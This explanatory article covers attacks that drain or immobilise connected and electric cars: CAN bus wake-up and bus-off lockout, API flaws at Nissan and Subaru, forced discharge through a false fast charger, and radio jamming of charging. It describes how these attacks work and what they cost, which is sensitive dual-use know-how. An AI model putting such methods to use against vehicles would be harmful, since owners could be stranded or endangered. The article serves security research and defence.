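# Attacks that immobilise connected cars and what they mean for the safety of automated driving

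## What an availability attack on a car is, and how it differs from data theft

An availability attack on a car, also called a denial-of-service attack, deliberately makes the vehicle, or a function or service it depends on, unusable or too slow to be useful. The attacker may drain the battery of a parked car, shut down one of the small computers inside it, cut its link to the maker's servers or deprive an automated driving system of sensor data. An attack immobilises the car if it prevents anyone from starting or driving it. Data theft copies information, such as where the car has been, who drove it or who owns it, but leaves the car in working order.

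The difference matters more as cars take over more of the driving. If a lane-keeping system stops working, the driver can steer by hand. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to do that, so if a camera or computer stops working, the car must stop safely on its own.

### The parts of a connected car

Electronic control units (ECUs) are the small computers that run a car's functions, from door locks to brakes, and a modern car has dozens of them. Most exchange short messages over shared wiring called the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, where every unit receives every message. In the basic protocol, a message carries an identifier for its type but no proof of which unit sent it. An attacker who controls one unit can therefore read the traffic and send messages under a forged identifier, as Cho, Kim and Shin explain in *Who Killed My Parked Car?* (2018). When the driver switches the car off,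 some units lose power completely, while others sleep, running only enough circuitry to detect a wake-up signal on the bus. Keyless entry and remote heating depend on these sleeping units.

The telematics unit is the control unit that links the car to the maker's servers, known as the back end, over the mobile network. When an owner uses a phone app to warm the car, the app sends a request to the back end, which should check who is asking. The back end then sends the command to the telematics unit, which puts a message on the car's internal network for the climate control. Records of trips and battery charge travel the other way.

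Every link in that path has to work, and some fail without an attack. Nissan warned American owners of the Leaf, its electric hatchback, that cars with an older telematics unit would lose remote climate control and driving history after 31 December 2016, because the mobile operator AT&T was closing its 2G network.

An electric car has two batteries. The large, high-voltage drive battery powers the motor. A small 12-volt battery, much like the one in a petrol car, powers the lights, wipers and control units, and a converter charges it from the drive battery. For safety, a heavy switch called a contactor disconnects the drive battery when the car is off, and the 12-volt battery supplies the current to close it again. Jalopnik's *Why Electric Cars Still Use Ordinary 12-Volt Batteries* gives this as a main reason that electric cars still have them. An electric car with a full drive battery and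 a flat 12-volt battery may therefore be unable to move. An attacker could try to drain either battery, and the 12-volt one empties sooner.

SAE International, an engineering body that sets many automotive standards, defines six levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels depend on who is supposed to drive and who is supposed to take over when something goes wrong, which SAE calls the fallback. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving while it is engaged. A Level 3 system can still require a person to take over. A Level 4 system handles its own fallback within set conditions, such as a particular city, and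 a Level 5 system would drive anywhere a person could. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a side street.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify the damage an attacker can do by which of three properties it affects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines these properties for government computer systems in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy it. Availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information".

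That wording suits a database better than a car, since a driver needs the brakes to work. A broader definition comes from dependability engineering, the study of how systems fail. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define availability as readiness for correct service. They distinguish it from reliability, which is the continuity of correct service, and safety, which is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. They also list three possible goals behind malicious faults: to disrupt or halt a service, to get at confidential information, or to modify the system improperly. These goals closely match the three security properties.

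Two of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry *availability* are useful for vehicles. Under the first, a service is available only if it arrives within an acceptable time, so an automated driving system that recognises a pedestrian correctly but two seconds late has lost availability even though every component is running. The second lists unnecessary power consumption among the effects of an availability attack, along with flooded networks and exhausted memory, so draining a car's battery also counts.

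### Measuring availability

Reliability engineers express availability as a number between 0 and 1, the share of time for which something is ready to use. Over a long period, a repairable machine alternates between working and waiting for repair. If the average working stretch is the mean time between failures (MTBF), and the average time to get it going again is the mean time to repair (MTTR), then the steady-state availability is

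A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

If a car has a disabling fault once in 10,000 hours and takes 10 hours to repair, its availability is 10,000 / 10,010, or 0.9990, and it is out of service for nearly 9 hours a year. If the same fault requires a tow and a long diagnosis, taking 48 hours in all, availability falls to 10,000 / 10,048, or 0.9952, and the lost time rises to about 42 hours a year, even though the car fails no more often.

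Availability depends only on the ratio of the mean time between failures to the mean repair time. To cause the same loss of availability while repairs still took 10 hours, an attacker would have to cut the mean time between failures from 10,000 hours to about 2,080, causing nearly five times as many failures. An attacker can therefore gain by slowing repair as well as by causing breakdowns. A fault that clears with a restart puts the car out of use for minutes, while one that leaves a mechanic replacing healthy parts one after another puts it out of use for days. An attack designed to leave no evidence makes the longer delay more likely.

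The formula leaves out several things that matter for safety. Brakes that failed for one second after every hour of driving would have an availability of 3,600 / 3,601, or 0.9997. That is higher than the availability of the car in the example, but the brakes would be unsafe. For a function in use at speed, continuity matters more than the long-run average, which is why Avižienis and colleagues keep reliability separate. The average also assumes that failures occur at random, whereas an attacker chooses the moment. Nor does it show whether failures coincide. In a fleet of a thousand cars with an availability of 0.9990 and independent faults, about one car is out of service at any time. The average is the same if a single shared cause stops all thousand cars at once for 10 hours in every 10,010.

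### The Nissan Leaf app

In January 2016 the security researcher Troy Hunt was teaching a workshop in Oslo when a student who owned a Nissan Leaf looked at the traffic between the car's phone app and Nissan's servers. The requests identified the car by its vehicle identification number (VIN) and contained nothing to show who had sent them. Hunt points out in *Controlling vehicle features of Nissan LEAFs across the globe via vulnerable APIs* that a VIN is not secret. On a Leaf it can be read through the windscreen, and the VINs of similar cars can differ only in their last few digits. Hunt and the student tried numbers close to the student's own, requesting only battery status to avoid disturbing anyone's car, until the server returned the data of a stranger's Leaf.

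Hunt then repeated the experiment from Australia with a willing owner, the British researcher Scott Helme, who sat in a cold, switched-off Leaf in Britain. Helme told Auto Express that there was a beep inside the car about ten seconds after Hunt loaded a web address (*Nissan Leaf phone app disabled over hacking risk*). The seat and steering wheel began to heat and the fans started.

The same gap exposed the time, distance and efficiency of Helme's trips going back almost two years. Hunt's account mentions no map coordinates, but Helme thought the record would be enough to predict when the house would be empty.

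The availability risk was a drained battery. Helme reasoned that someone could strand an owner by repeatedly switching on the climate control while the car was parked for ten hours. Neither researcher tried this, so the attack is plausible but undemonstrated. *Vulnerabilities of Electric Vehicle Battery Packs to Cyberattacks* (2017) puts the loss from attacks on an electric car's auxiliary equipment at up to 20% of its charge per hour. The Leaf's app could not unlock or start the car remotely, and Nissan said that the flaw affected no other critical driving elements.

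Hunt reported the problem on 23 January and published on 24 February, after finding that Canadian owners had been discussing a similar gap on an open forum since December. Nissan took the service offline the next day. Hunt approved, and told the BBC that Nissan evidently could not secure it quickly, according to *Hack warning shuts down Nissan's online electric car app* in The Irish Times. The shutdown was meant to stop strangers from reading trip records and running the heating, but it also stopped owners from using the heating remotely. Nissan chose this loss of availability to protect confidentiality and integrity.

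Nissan later withdrew the app from older cars, and such services often disappear for commercial or technical reasons. When Britain's 2G network was due to close, Nissan announced the end of the app for around 3,000 electric cars made before 2016, according to the BBC's *Nissan accused of dumping its electric car pioneers*. In March 2026 it did the same for Leafs made before 2019. Burnett (2026), in *Nissan pulling plug on NissanConnectEV app at the end of March*, writes that the service had apparently become unviable to maintain. Neither withdrawal was an attack, but the result for an owner on a frosty morning is the same as if someone had attacked the server.

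### What battery data can give away

A battery can also reveal private information. In *Leaky Batteries*, Marchiori and Conti (2025) asked how much someone could infer about a driver from an electric car's power consumption alone. Security researchers call this a side-channel attack because the attacker infers the secret from a by-product of the system's normal operation, without breaking any encryption.

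The method starts with readings from the battery's control electronics of charge remaining, energy used and energy recovered in braking. Single readings were enough for some inferences. For others, the researchers split the readings into short windows, computed many statistics for each window, and trained standard classification programs to match the patterns to a driver or a place. Across seven questions, the best results averaged 95.4% correct.

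That average combines results from simulated and real trips. The data on driving style, car model, number of occupants and use of auxiliary equipment came from 42,525 simulated trips over 21 routes. The data on the driver's identity and the start and end of the trip came from only 58 real trips, made over four days in the Basque Country in a Nissan Leaf and a Dacia Spring. The best program identified the right driver out of four in 94.2% of cases and the right destination out of ten in 93.5%. A small neural network given the same driver data was right in only 31.7% of cases, little better than guessing, which Marchiori and Conti attribute to the limited range of settings they tried.

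The results also call for caution because the paper describes using 80% of the processed data for training and 20% for testing, but does not mention keeping each trip within one portion. If windows from one journey ended up in both, the programs may have recognised the journey more than the driver. The study also assumes that the attacker already has the battery data and knows the places the driver usually visits. It is good evidence that battery data deserve protection, but weaker evidence that a stranger could identify drivers in ordinary traffic.

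The proposed defence is to average the readings over longer periods, which blurs the patterns. With 100 readings to a window, accuracy fell to about 45% for driving style and 42% for car model. Because the car needs the data to run, deleting them is not an option, and averaging them also leaves legitimate functions with less detail.

### Denial and theft compared

Copying Helme's trip history would have done no harm that day. A stolen record does harm later, if somebody uses it, and that risk has no end because the owner cannot take the copy back. An outage does most of its harm while it lasts. Avižienis and colleagues grade availability failures by the length of the outage and confidentiality failures by the type of information disclosed. Still, restoring a car's service does not undo a missed hospital appointment or a collision, and some attacks leave lasting damage to the hardware. *Vulnerabilities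 of Electric Vehicle Battery Packs to Cyberattacks* warns that overcharging attacks could cut a new battery pack's life to less than a year.

Data theft gives the owner no reason to investigate, because the car keeps working. An availability attack is noticed as soon as someone tries to use the car, but the owner sees only that it will not start. Flat batteries and dead control units are everyday faults, so a garage has little reason to suspect sabotage. Cho and colleagues describe an attacker who exploits this by immobilising the car before the driver returns and leaving no other trace.

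If garages record deliberately caused failures as ordinary breakdowns, a shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Conversely, hundreds of cars stopping at once may look like an attack but result from a bad software update or a network fault, and only an investigation can establish the cause.

The defences differ too. Encryption makes a stolen file unreadable, but it cannot charge a battery or restart a control unit. Cho and colleagues found that neither encryption nor message authentication, a cryptographic check on who sent a message, prevents an attacker on the bus from waking a car's sleeping control units. The wake-up signal is kept simple so that the circuit waiting for it can run on almost no power. It can be as little as a short pulse, and the circuit responds before any software can check where it came from. Keeping a function running takes other measures,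 such as spare components, limits on how much power or computing time any one request can use, and a quick way to restore service. Some measures protect against both data theft and availability attacks. If Nissan's server had checked who was sending requests, strangers could not have read the trips or turned on the heating.

Both kinds of attack scale through the back end, where one weakness can give an attacker access to the records or the controls of every car a company has sold. Copying a million trip histories harms a million people more or less separately, but a million cars that stop together also block roads and need the same tow trucks and mechanics, which delays repairs for all of them. A large enough attack therefore worsens both numbers in the formula at once, because failures become more frequent and repairs take longer.

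Stolen data can seriously endanger people, for example when a stalker obtains a year of someone's movements. But someone has to act on the data to cause an injury, while the loss of a vehicle function at speed can cause one directly. The risk depends on what the car is doing and who is driving it. A car that won't leave the driveway is usually a nuisance, but being unable to drive can be dangerous in an emergency or on a remote road in winter. In a moving car at Levels 0 to 2, a driver is already watching the road and can compensate for the loss of an assistance function, though not always for the loss of steering or brakes. At Level 4, the automated system itself must bring the vehicle to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, using whatever still works after the attack.

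### Where the distinction breaks down

An attacker can usually use the same access to steal data or to disable cars. On 20 November 2024 the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found a way into the website that Subaru's employees used to manage its connected cars. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes a password-reset function that accepted any valid employee address without confirmation, and a second login check that existed only in the browser. One hijacked employee account gave access to a year of location history, accurate to within five metres, for nearly any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. It could also be used to start, stop, lock and unlock the cars remotely.

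Curry looked up some 1,600 recorded positions of a family member's car, and then unlocked a friend's car with the friend's permission. The friend received no notification. Subaru fixed the vulnerability within a day of the report, and according to Curry nobody had exploited it maliciously. The two researchers got in by setting a new password on an employee's account rather than stealing the existing one. This breach of integrity gave them access to both the private records and the physical commands.

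A later attack on a Leaf built in 2020 went further into the vehicle. Researchers at the security company PCAutomotive got in through the Bluetooth connection of the infotainment system, the dashboard computer for music and navigation, and then set up a lasting connection over the mobile network. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that they could track the car, record conversations in the cabin and operate the doors, lights and wipers. The same access let them turn the steering wheel while the car was moving.

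The research literature has the same overlap. Marchiori and Conti list a compromised telematics unit as one way to obtain battery data for spying on a driver. Cho and colleagues also start from a compromised telematics unit, but use it to immobilise the car. A carmaker that finds an intruder in that unit cannot tell from the entry point alone whether the intruder meant to steal data or disable the car.

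Attackers often deny use of a car by forging a command, which is a breach of integrity. The request that switched on Helme's heating was a false instruction that the server accepted as the owner's, and only its possible result, an empty battery, concerned availability. The heating command could also leak personal data. When the student in Oslo sent one, the server's reply included a user ID that was a variation of the student's real name. Avižienis and colleagues account for forged commands by counting availability as a security property only when it is availability for authorised actions. By that definition, a car that anyone can start over the internet is insecure even if it has always started for its owner.

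## Draining or locking out a parked car

Some of the electronics in a locked, parked car keep running so that it can detect its key, respond to the phone app and sound the alarm if a thief opens a door. An attacker who has reached the internal wiring can keep those electronics busy until the 12-volt battery is flat, or can shut down the unit that recognises the key. In an electric car, an attacker can also reach the drive battery through the charging port, which two research groups have used to take charge out of parked cars.

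### What stays on when the car is off

Whether a control unit loses power when the car is parked depends on how it is connected to the battery. Cho and colleagues describe the German standard DIN 72552, which gives each type of connection a number. Terminal 15 carries current only while the ignition is on, so the units connected to it, normally including engine control, have no power in a parked car. Terminal 30 is always live and supplies the units needed while the car is parked, such as those for keyless entry, the door locks and the alarm.

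The units on terminal 30 sleep most of the time to save the battery. While a unit sleeps, only its transceiver, the chip that connects it to the CAN bus, stays on. Carmakers aim for less than 300 microamps per sleeping unit, and many get below 100. A unit that is awake draws several milliamps. With its units asleep, a car can usually stand for 25 to 40 days and still start.

A sleeping transceiver has to detect the wake-up signal within that tiny power budget. To recognise a particular coded message, it would need a running clock and digital logic, which draw current constantly. A resistor and a capacitor can distinguish a long pulse from a short one using almost no power. Carmakers also wanted sleeping units to be back on the bus within 100 milliseconds. They agreed on a signal that the standard ISO 11898-5 defines by its duration alone.

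### Why any message wakes the bus

A CAN bus is always at one of two voltage levels, called dominant (for a 0) and recessive (for a 1). If two units transmit different levels at once, the dominant level prevails. Under ISO 11898-5, a dominant level wakes a unit if it lasts at least as long as the transceiver's filter time, which is between 0.5 and 5 microseconds depending on the chip, so a dominant level longer than 5 microseconds always wakes a unit.

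The length of a bit is one divided by the bit rate. On a bus that runs at 500 kbit/s, a common speed in cars, that gives

1 / 500,000 seconds = 2 microseconds

In every ordinary data message, the protocol fixes the three bits right after the identifier at 0. At 2 microseconds per bit, they hold the bus dominant for 6 microseconds, one more than even the slowest transceiver needs. On a bus at 200 kbit/s or below, each bit lasts at least 5 microseconds, so a single 0 is enough.

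A message therefore wakes every sleeping unit on the bus, whatever its content. Cho and colleagues tested this with a message that had as few 0s as possible, setting its adjustable fields to all 1s, and it still woke the units.

Message authentication and encryption cannot prevent waking, because the three fixed 0s come before the data part of the message, which carries the authentication code. A message with a wrong code, or no code, still contains the 0s.

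### How much of the car wakes up

In 2020, Cho, Shin and colleagues, including two from Ford, published *Off is Not Off*, which reports tests on 11 vehicles from model years 2008 to 2017. The vehicles included saloons, SUVs, a pick-up truck, a plug-in hybrid and a battery electric car. With the ignition off, the researchers sent a wake-up message through the diagnostic port, the socket that mechanics use to read fault codes. They then counted the types of message that appeared on the bus and compared the total with that when the ignition was on.

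Units woke in every car except the 2008 model, though in a 2013 model only one did. In the nine cars from 2015 to 2017, between 49% and 95% of the message types reappeared, averaging 75%. One unit can send many types of message, so these figures do not give the share of units that woke. The manufacturer of one 2017 car supplied its confidential catalogue of messages, which let the researchers trace each type to its sender. In that car, all but two units had woken on the bus for doors, seats, lights and heating, but only 4 of 13 had on the bus for safety-critical functions.

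The difference between old and new cars comes from their standby functions. A 2008 car with an ordinary key does little while parked, but a car with hands-free boot opening, remote heating and keyless start has many units asleep, and each added function gives an attacker more to wake. The engine's units usually have no power while the car is parked, so an attacker cannot drive it away by this method, but the researchers did unlock the doors and open the boot on four vehicles.

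These tests started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The researchers plugged their equipment into the car or used the maker's own phone app, and relied on earlier work by others to show that a remote intruder could take over a plug-in device, an app or the telematics unit. The telematics unit would suit an attacker well because it stays on, at least at intervals, while the car is parked, and it usually has a backup power supply.

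### How long the battery lasts

A unit that receives no further messages goes back to sleep after a preset time, so an attacker has to keep repeating the wake-up message. This alone raises the current drawn, and sending the woken units commands, such as to run the air conditioning, raises it much more. An attacker has to know which message does what, and manufacturers keep this secret. The Michigan researchers worked it out by comparing the traffic before and during ordinary actions such as unlocking a door.

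They clamped a current meter around the battery cable of four vehicles from different manufacturers and averaged each reading over five minutes. At rest, every vehicle drew less than 0.1 amps. From the higher readings they calculated how long a battery would last:

t = C / I

C is the battery's capacity in ampere-hours, and I is the current in amps. To compare the vehicles, they assumed that each had a full 45 ampere-hour battery.

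| Load | Compact SUV (2019) | Mid-size SUV (2017) | Pick-up truck (2017) | Electric saloon (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units awake, nothing else | 2.5 A, 18.0 h | 4.5 A, 10.0 h | 5.0 A, 9.0 h | 5.6 A, 8.0 h |
| Doors locking and unlocking | 9.2 A, 4.9 h | 9.4 A, 4.8 h | 8.7 A, 5.2 h | 5.4 A, 8.3 h |
| Power mode changed, dashboard lit | 12.7 A, 3.5 h | 13.8 A, 3.3 h | 20.0 A, 2.3 h | battery charging at 9.5 A |
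| Boot open, lights on | 14.5 A, 3.1 h | 20.0 A, 2.3 h | no figure | no figure |
| Air conditioning at maximum | 26.3 A, 1.7 h | 33.1 A, 1.4 h | 40.0 A, 1.1 h | battery charging at 4.7 A |

In the compact SUV, the air conditioning drew 26.3 amps, which would drain the 45 amp-hour battery in 1.7 hours. With the seat heating on and the power mode changed as well, the current reached 50.4 amps. That is about 20 times the current with the units merely awake, although the paper gives the factor as 25. The battery would then last about 53 minutes, which is the basis for the claim in the paper's abstract that an attacker can drain a battery within an hour in the worst case. At 0.1 amps, the same battery would last 450 hours, or nearly 19 days.

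All these times are calculations. Cho and colleagues measured for five minutes and did not run any battery until it was empty, and they note that other battery sizes and built-in power-saving measures would change the result. Some corrections shorten the times. A lead-acid battery delivers less of its rated capacity when the current is high, an effect that Peukert's law describes:

t = H × (C / (I × H))^k

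H is the number of hours over which the manufacturer rated the battery, often 20, and k is about 1.2 for a typical lead-acid battery. At 26.3 amps, the formula gives a discharge time of just over one hour instead of 1.7 hours.

A petrol car can also fail to start long before its battery is empty. In their 2018 paper, Cho and colleagues assumed that a parked car's battery is 70% full and that a cold start can require as much as 50%. That leaves a fifth of the capacity, or 9 ampere-hours, for an attacker to drain. Based on the later measurements, draining that much from the compact SUV would take about 20 minutes with the air conditioning at full power, or 3.6 hours if the attacker only keeps the units awake.

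The 2018 measurements were far lower. The researchers wired a multimeter into the battery circuit of a single car and recorded 12.2 milliamps at rest, 42 with the units awake, and 153.3 with the power mode changed, the doors locking and unlocking and the boot open. Even at the highest of these currents, the 9 ampere-hours would have lasted 2.4 days, and with only the units awake they would have lasted nearly nine. The wake-up currents in the 2020 table are 60 to 130 times higher. Differences between cars can hardly explain so large a gap. Lit lamps would better explain the 2020 figures, since even one 5-watt bulb draws about 0.4 amps at 12 volts. The two sets of measurements do not show whether an attack typically takes a few hours or a week, and one that takes a few hours is a much greater threat.

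In the electric saloon, the stronger commands charged the 12-volt battery instead of draining it, because changing the power mode or running the air conditioning switched on the converter that charges it from the drive battery. The researchers infer that an attacker could drain the drive battery this way, but it would be slow. A load of 50 amps at 12 volts is 0.6 kilowatts, which would take 100 hours to use up a 60 kWh drive battery. An air-conditioning compressor that runs directly off the drive battery would add to that load.

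Keeping the electric car's units awake drew 5.6 amps, and locking and unlocking its doors drew 5.4. Neither started the converter during the measurement. At those rates, either of these milder attacks would flatten the 12-volt battery in a little over eight hours and leave the car unable to connect its drive battery, however full that was. A five-minute reading is too short to show whether the converter would have switched on later, as the voltage fell. Some cars do recharge the 12-volt battery in time. Torque News, a motoring website, quotes a Hyundai service notice for a software update under which a parked car keeps charging its 12-volt battery until the drive battery is down to 10%.

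### Shutting out the key

The other attack in the Michigan papers takes a few seconds, and the attacker can carry it out without knowing the manufacturer's secret messages. Cho and colleagues call it denial of body control, after the units that run the doors, locks and lights. It exploits a safety rule that makes a control unit disconnect itself from the CAN bus after too many transmission errors, a state known as bus-off. The attacker wakes the sleeping units and then disturbs the bus to cause enough errors that they all disconnect.

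Most units recover from bus-off by themselves. But ISO 11898-1 also allows a unit to stay off until it receives a request from the user, and the manufacturer's software determines what counts as a request. When the researchers attacked a parked 2017 car, every unit on the bus went into bus-off. Most recovered, but six types of message never returned. All six came from the remote control module, which authenticates the key.

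With that module off, the car did not detect its key, even when the key lay in front of the dashboard. Modern keys have a backup chip for starting the car when the key's battery is dead, but the same module handled the backup, so that failed too. The only way into the car was the metal key blade hidden inside the fob, which opened the door but could not start the engine. The researchers restored the car by disconnecting the 12-volt battery and reconnecting it a few minutes later.

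They suspect the manufacturer chose this setting, which locked out the car's owner, to deter thieves. If an anti-theft unit restarted automatically after every disturbance, a thief might learn to exploit the restart.

The result comes from one car. The manufacturer that supplied it restricted the tests, and the researchers did not want to risk their own vehicles. The attack worked repeatedly on that car, and the error rule applies to every CAN network, but the recovery setting differs between manufacturers and even between units in one vehicle. If the remote control module restarts automatically, the car would lose keyless entry only for a moment. Cho and colleagues think this attack may work on fewer models than the battery drain.

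An owner whose key does nothing will probably replace the key's battery and, if that does not help, have the car towed in for a new 12-volt battery. If the key has been locked out, the new car battery would seem to fix the problem, because the mechanic has to disconnect the old one to fit it, and that resets the module. The garage would then record a bad battery as the cause.

An attack that drains a car's battery could go unnoticed among the many genuine battery faults. In a survey between April and June 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? found 12-volt battery problems in 16.1% of Hyundai's electric cars over a year, and in 27.3% of one model, the Ioniq 5. The rate for Toyota's full hybrids was 10.3%. At Hyundai's rate, 10,000 cars would have about 1,610 faults a year. An attacker who flattened the batteries of 50 of those cars would raise that number by about 3%, too small a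 rise to notice in the warranty statistics.

### Taking charge out through the charging port

The attacks described so far require access to the car's internal network, but an attacker who can reach an electric car's charging port may not need it. In direct-current fast charging, only the car's contactors separate the cable from the drive battery, and they must stay open until the charger is ready. If they closed while the battery was at 400 volts and the charger at zero, a huge current would flow. With a circuit resistance of 0.1 ohms, for example, it would be 400 / 0.1 = 4,000 amps.

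The Combined Charging System (CCS), one of the most widely used fast-charging systems, avoids this with a step called precharge. The charger raises the voltage at its pins until it matches the battery's and reports the value to the car. The battery management system, the computer that manages the drive battery, should then check that the voltages match and close the contactors. Many chargers still use DIN 70121, an early communication protocol that neither encrypts messages nor verifies who sent them. It requires the voltages to match but does not specify how the car checks this, so a manufacturer can have the car measure the voltage with a sensor or simply accept the charger's report.

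*DrainDead* (Löw, Bayerl and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference in August 2025, describes a prototype that discharges parked electric cars through the port and reports tests on vehicles from various manufacturers. A year later, *HotWire* (Chen, Shahriar and colleagues, 2026) described a similar attack, developed independently. According to *HotWire*, the *DrainDead* tests covered 13 vehicles from a European fleet. The Hyundai Ioniq 6, the only model in both studies, gave consistent results.

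Chen and colleagues built a false charger from about $180 worth of ordinary parts, with a bank of light bulbs in place of a power supply. It followed the protocol up to the precharge step and then reported a voltage that matched the battery's, although there was no voltage at its pins. Three of the four cars tested closed their contactors and began to power the bulbs. None of the three displayed a warning or stopped the discharge. The fourth, a Tesla Model Y, measured the voltage with its own sensor, did not connect, and recorded that the external voltage check had failed.

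| Car | Drive battery | Longest discharge | Estimated energy | Share of battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxgen n7 | 60 kWh | 60 min | 1.25 kWh | 2.1% |
| Hyundai Ioniq 6 | 77.4 kWh | about 26 min | 0.5 kWh | 0.6% |
| CMC, unpublished model | 76.5 kWh | about 2 min | 0.05 kWh | 0.07% |
| Tesla Model Y | 75 kWh | none | none | none |

None of the cars tested came close to being too drained to start, although the researchers' project page describes *HotWire* as a way to drain an electric car "until it won't start". The Luxgen still had about 98% of its starting charge when the researchers ended the session. InsideEVs, a news site, reported that an old Tesla Model S lost about 11 kWh in 13 days just by standing unplugged. At that rate, a car loses 1.25 kWh in a day and a half without any attack.

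The energy figures are also rough because the researchers did not measure the current. They multiplied the bulbs' rated power, 1.25 kilowatts, by the time. The bulbs were each rated for 220 volts and wired in parallel, but the Luxgen's battery reported about 411 volts. At that voltage they would draw well over their rated power, or burn out. However, the false charger kept the session going by repeating the precharge step, so current may not have flowed for the whole hour. The true figure could be higher or lower than 1.25 kWh.

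If the 1.25 kW figure is correct, a full 60 kWh battery would last 48 hours and the Ioniq 6's would last 62. Chen and colleagues calculate that an eight-hour overnight attack would remove 10 kWh, a quarter of the charge in a small city car with a 40 kWh battery. That would be a sixth of the Luxgen's charge. A car parked almost empty is most at risk. At 10% charge, the Luxgen would have 6 kWh left, which the bulbs could use up in just under five hours.

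A larger load would drain the battery faster. The engineering company FEV's *Accelerated discharger for battery electric vehicles* (2024) advertises equipment that lets test laboratories empty a drive battery at a chosen power without dismantling the car. At 5 kilowatts, a 60 kWh battery would be empty in 12 hours. But the attacker would have to leave a box beside the car all night, connected to the port by a thick cable and giving off as much heat as two or three fan heaters. The tests show that several production cars will connect their drive batteries to a false charger. It is reasonable to extrapolate that an attacker could strand a car this way, most plausibly one with little charge in a place where nobody is looking.

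### Stopping a car from charging

Preventing a battery from charging takes much less effort. The car and a CCS charger exchange data as a weak high-frequency signal on the charging cable, which is unshielded and so also acts as an aerial. Köhler, Baker and colleagues showed in *Brokenwire* (2022) that a radio transmitter could exploit this. The modems at both ends avoid collisions by waiting until the line is free, and a suitable radio signal makes the line appear busy. The car and charger can then no longer communicate, and the charging session ends.

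The researchers tested seven vehicles and 18 chargers, and the attack succeeded on all of them. It worked with less than 1 watt of power from up to 47 metres away, through a fence, between the floors of a car park and from a passing car. It could also stop several vehicles charging at once. After the signal stopped, none of the vehicles resumed charging until someone unplugged it and plugged it in again, according to the University of Oxford, where the work originated. The attack did not permanently damage any of the cars or chargers.

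*Brokenwire* leaves the battery with the charge it already had, so a private owner who notices will usually lose an hour. If a depot charges its vans or buses overnight with nobody present, all of them could be short of charge in the morning. That outage would last longer because there are more vehicles and a person has to go to each plug. A fleet of driverless cars would have the same weakness if it relied on unattended charging.

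*Physical-Layer Signal Injection Attacks on EV Charging Ports* (2025) describes a device that changes the electrical signals by which a car recognises that a plug is present. The device stopped charging on every car tested. On some cars it could also keep the charging plug locked in place, so that the car could not leave even with a full battery. A Tesla Model 3 and a Li Auto L7 with European CCS ports were immune to the locking attack. *DCeption* (2026) presents wireless man-in-the-middle attacks on CCS, in which the attacker gets between car and charger and can relay or change their messages, not just block them.

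### Defences and what they cost

Authentication cannot stop a wake-up, but a monitor could watch for unusual ones, such as a parked car waking every few seconds all night. A monitor that is always on would drain the battery it is supposed to protect. With the 2018 figures, a car that drew 12.2 milliamps could stand for 30.7 days, and a monitor that drew another 5 milliamps would cut this to 21.8 days. Cho and colleagues suggest letting the monitor sleep too. It could wake with the other units and only record how often this happens, or wake at intervals to check whether the battery has lost a lot of charge. Either method can detect a drain that takes hours. A lockout takes only seconds, so an alert is of little use unless the car can also repair the damage.

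Carmakers have also planned a more selective wake-up, mainly to save energy, in which a unit responds only to particular messages. An attacker who can read the bus could learn those messages by observing which ones wake the units. The Michigan group also expects that selective wake-up would leave some units asleep instead of fully unpowered as they are today, which would give an attacker more units to wake.

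Limits on power use are simpler. A car could shut off its heating, air conditioning and lights once its 12-volt battery falls below a set level. Suppose it does so at 60% of a 45 ampere-hour battery and needs 50% to start. The reserve is 4.5 ampere-hours, enough for 15 days at 12.2 milliamps. But if the attacker keeps the units awake and they draw 2.5 amps, as in the compact SUV, the reserve lasts less than two hours. To be effective, the limit would have to apply to the units themselves, so that the car stopped responding to wake-up signals below the set level. The owner would then lose keyless entry and remote heating and have to unlock the car with the metal key, but it would still start.

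A more direct remedy for the lockout is to let the remote control module restart. Manufacturers would have to weigh this against the risks, since a faulty module that keeps reconnecting can disrupt the whole bus, and an automatic restart might help a thief. As a compromise, they could allow a few restarts with growing pauses between them, or treat the use of the metal key in the driver's door as the user's request for a restart. The owner could then get the car working again without a tow truck or a spanner.

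Kang Shin, one of the Michigan researchers, has also worked on an anti-theft system named Battery Sleuth. Drivers perform a sequence of actions they have chosen, such as operating the lights and wipers, and the system recognises them from the small voltage changes this causes in the 12-volt system. Because it uses neither the key's radio signal nor the CAN bus, an attacker who controls those cannot imitate the driver. Battery Sleuth protects more against theft than against the attacks described here. It cannot recharge a flat battery, and because the car will not start until it recognises the driver, a fault in the system could leave the owner stranded.

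The main defence against forced discharge through the charging port is to measure the voltage before closing the contactors, as Tesla's car already did. According to Chen and colleagues, the vulnerable cars have suitable sensors but do not use them at this step, so a software update would be enough. Two of the four manufacturers promised one within 6 to 12 months. Most of the cost is in safety testing, because an error in this software could connect a high-voltage battery at the wrong moment or prevent the car from charging. Cars without the sensors would need changes inside the sealed battery housing, which is too expensive for vehicles already on the road.

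A voltage check alone may not be enough. Evniculus' *Tesla V2L discharger*, a commercial device, simulates a fast-charging session and then draws up to 5 kilowatts from a Tesla to run household appliances. A device could satisfy a voltage sensor by briefly applying a real voltage, so Chen and colleagues also recommend that the car monitor the direction of the current and open the contactors if charge flows out without permission.

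Encryption would help less. The newer charging standard, ISO 15118-20, requires it, along with certificates that prove identity. Chen and colleagues say at one point that the standard eliminates forced discharge, but elsewhere they argue, more convincingly, that a car that accepts a voltage report without measuring the voltage is still vulnerable when the report is encrypted. Certificates would shut out a home-made charger but not a genuine one under an attacker's control. A car that required encryption today would also often be unable to charge, because only 12% of the 325 chargers covered in *Current Affairs* (2024) supported it.

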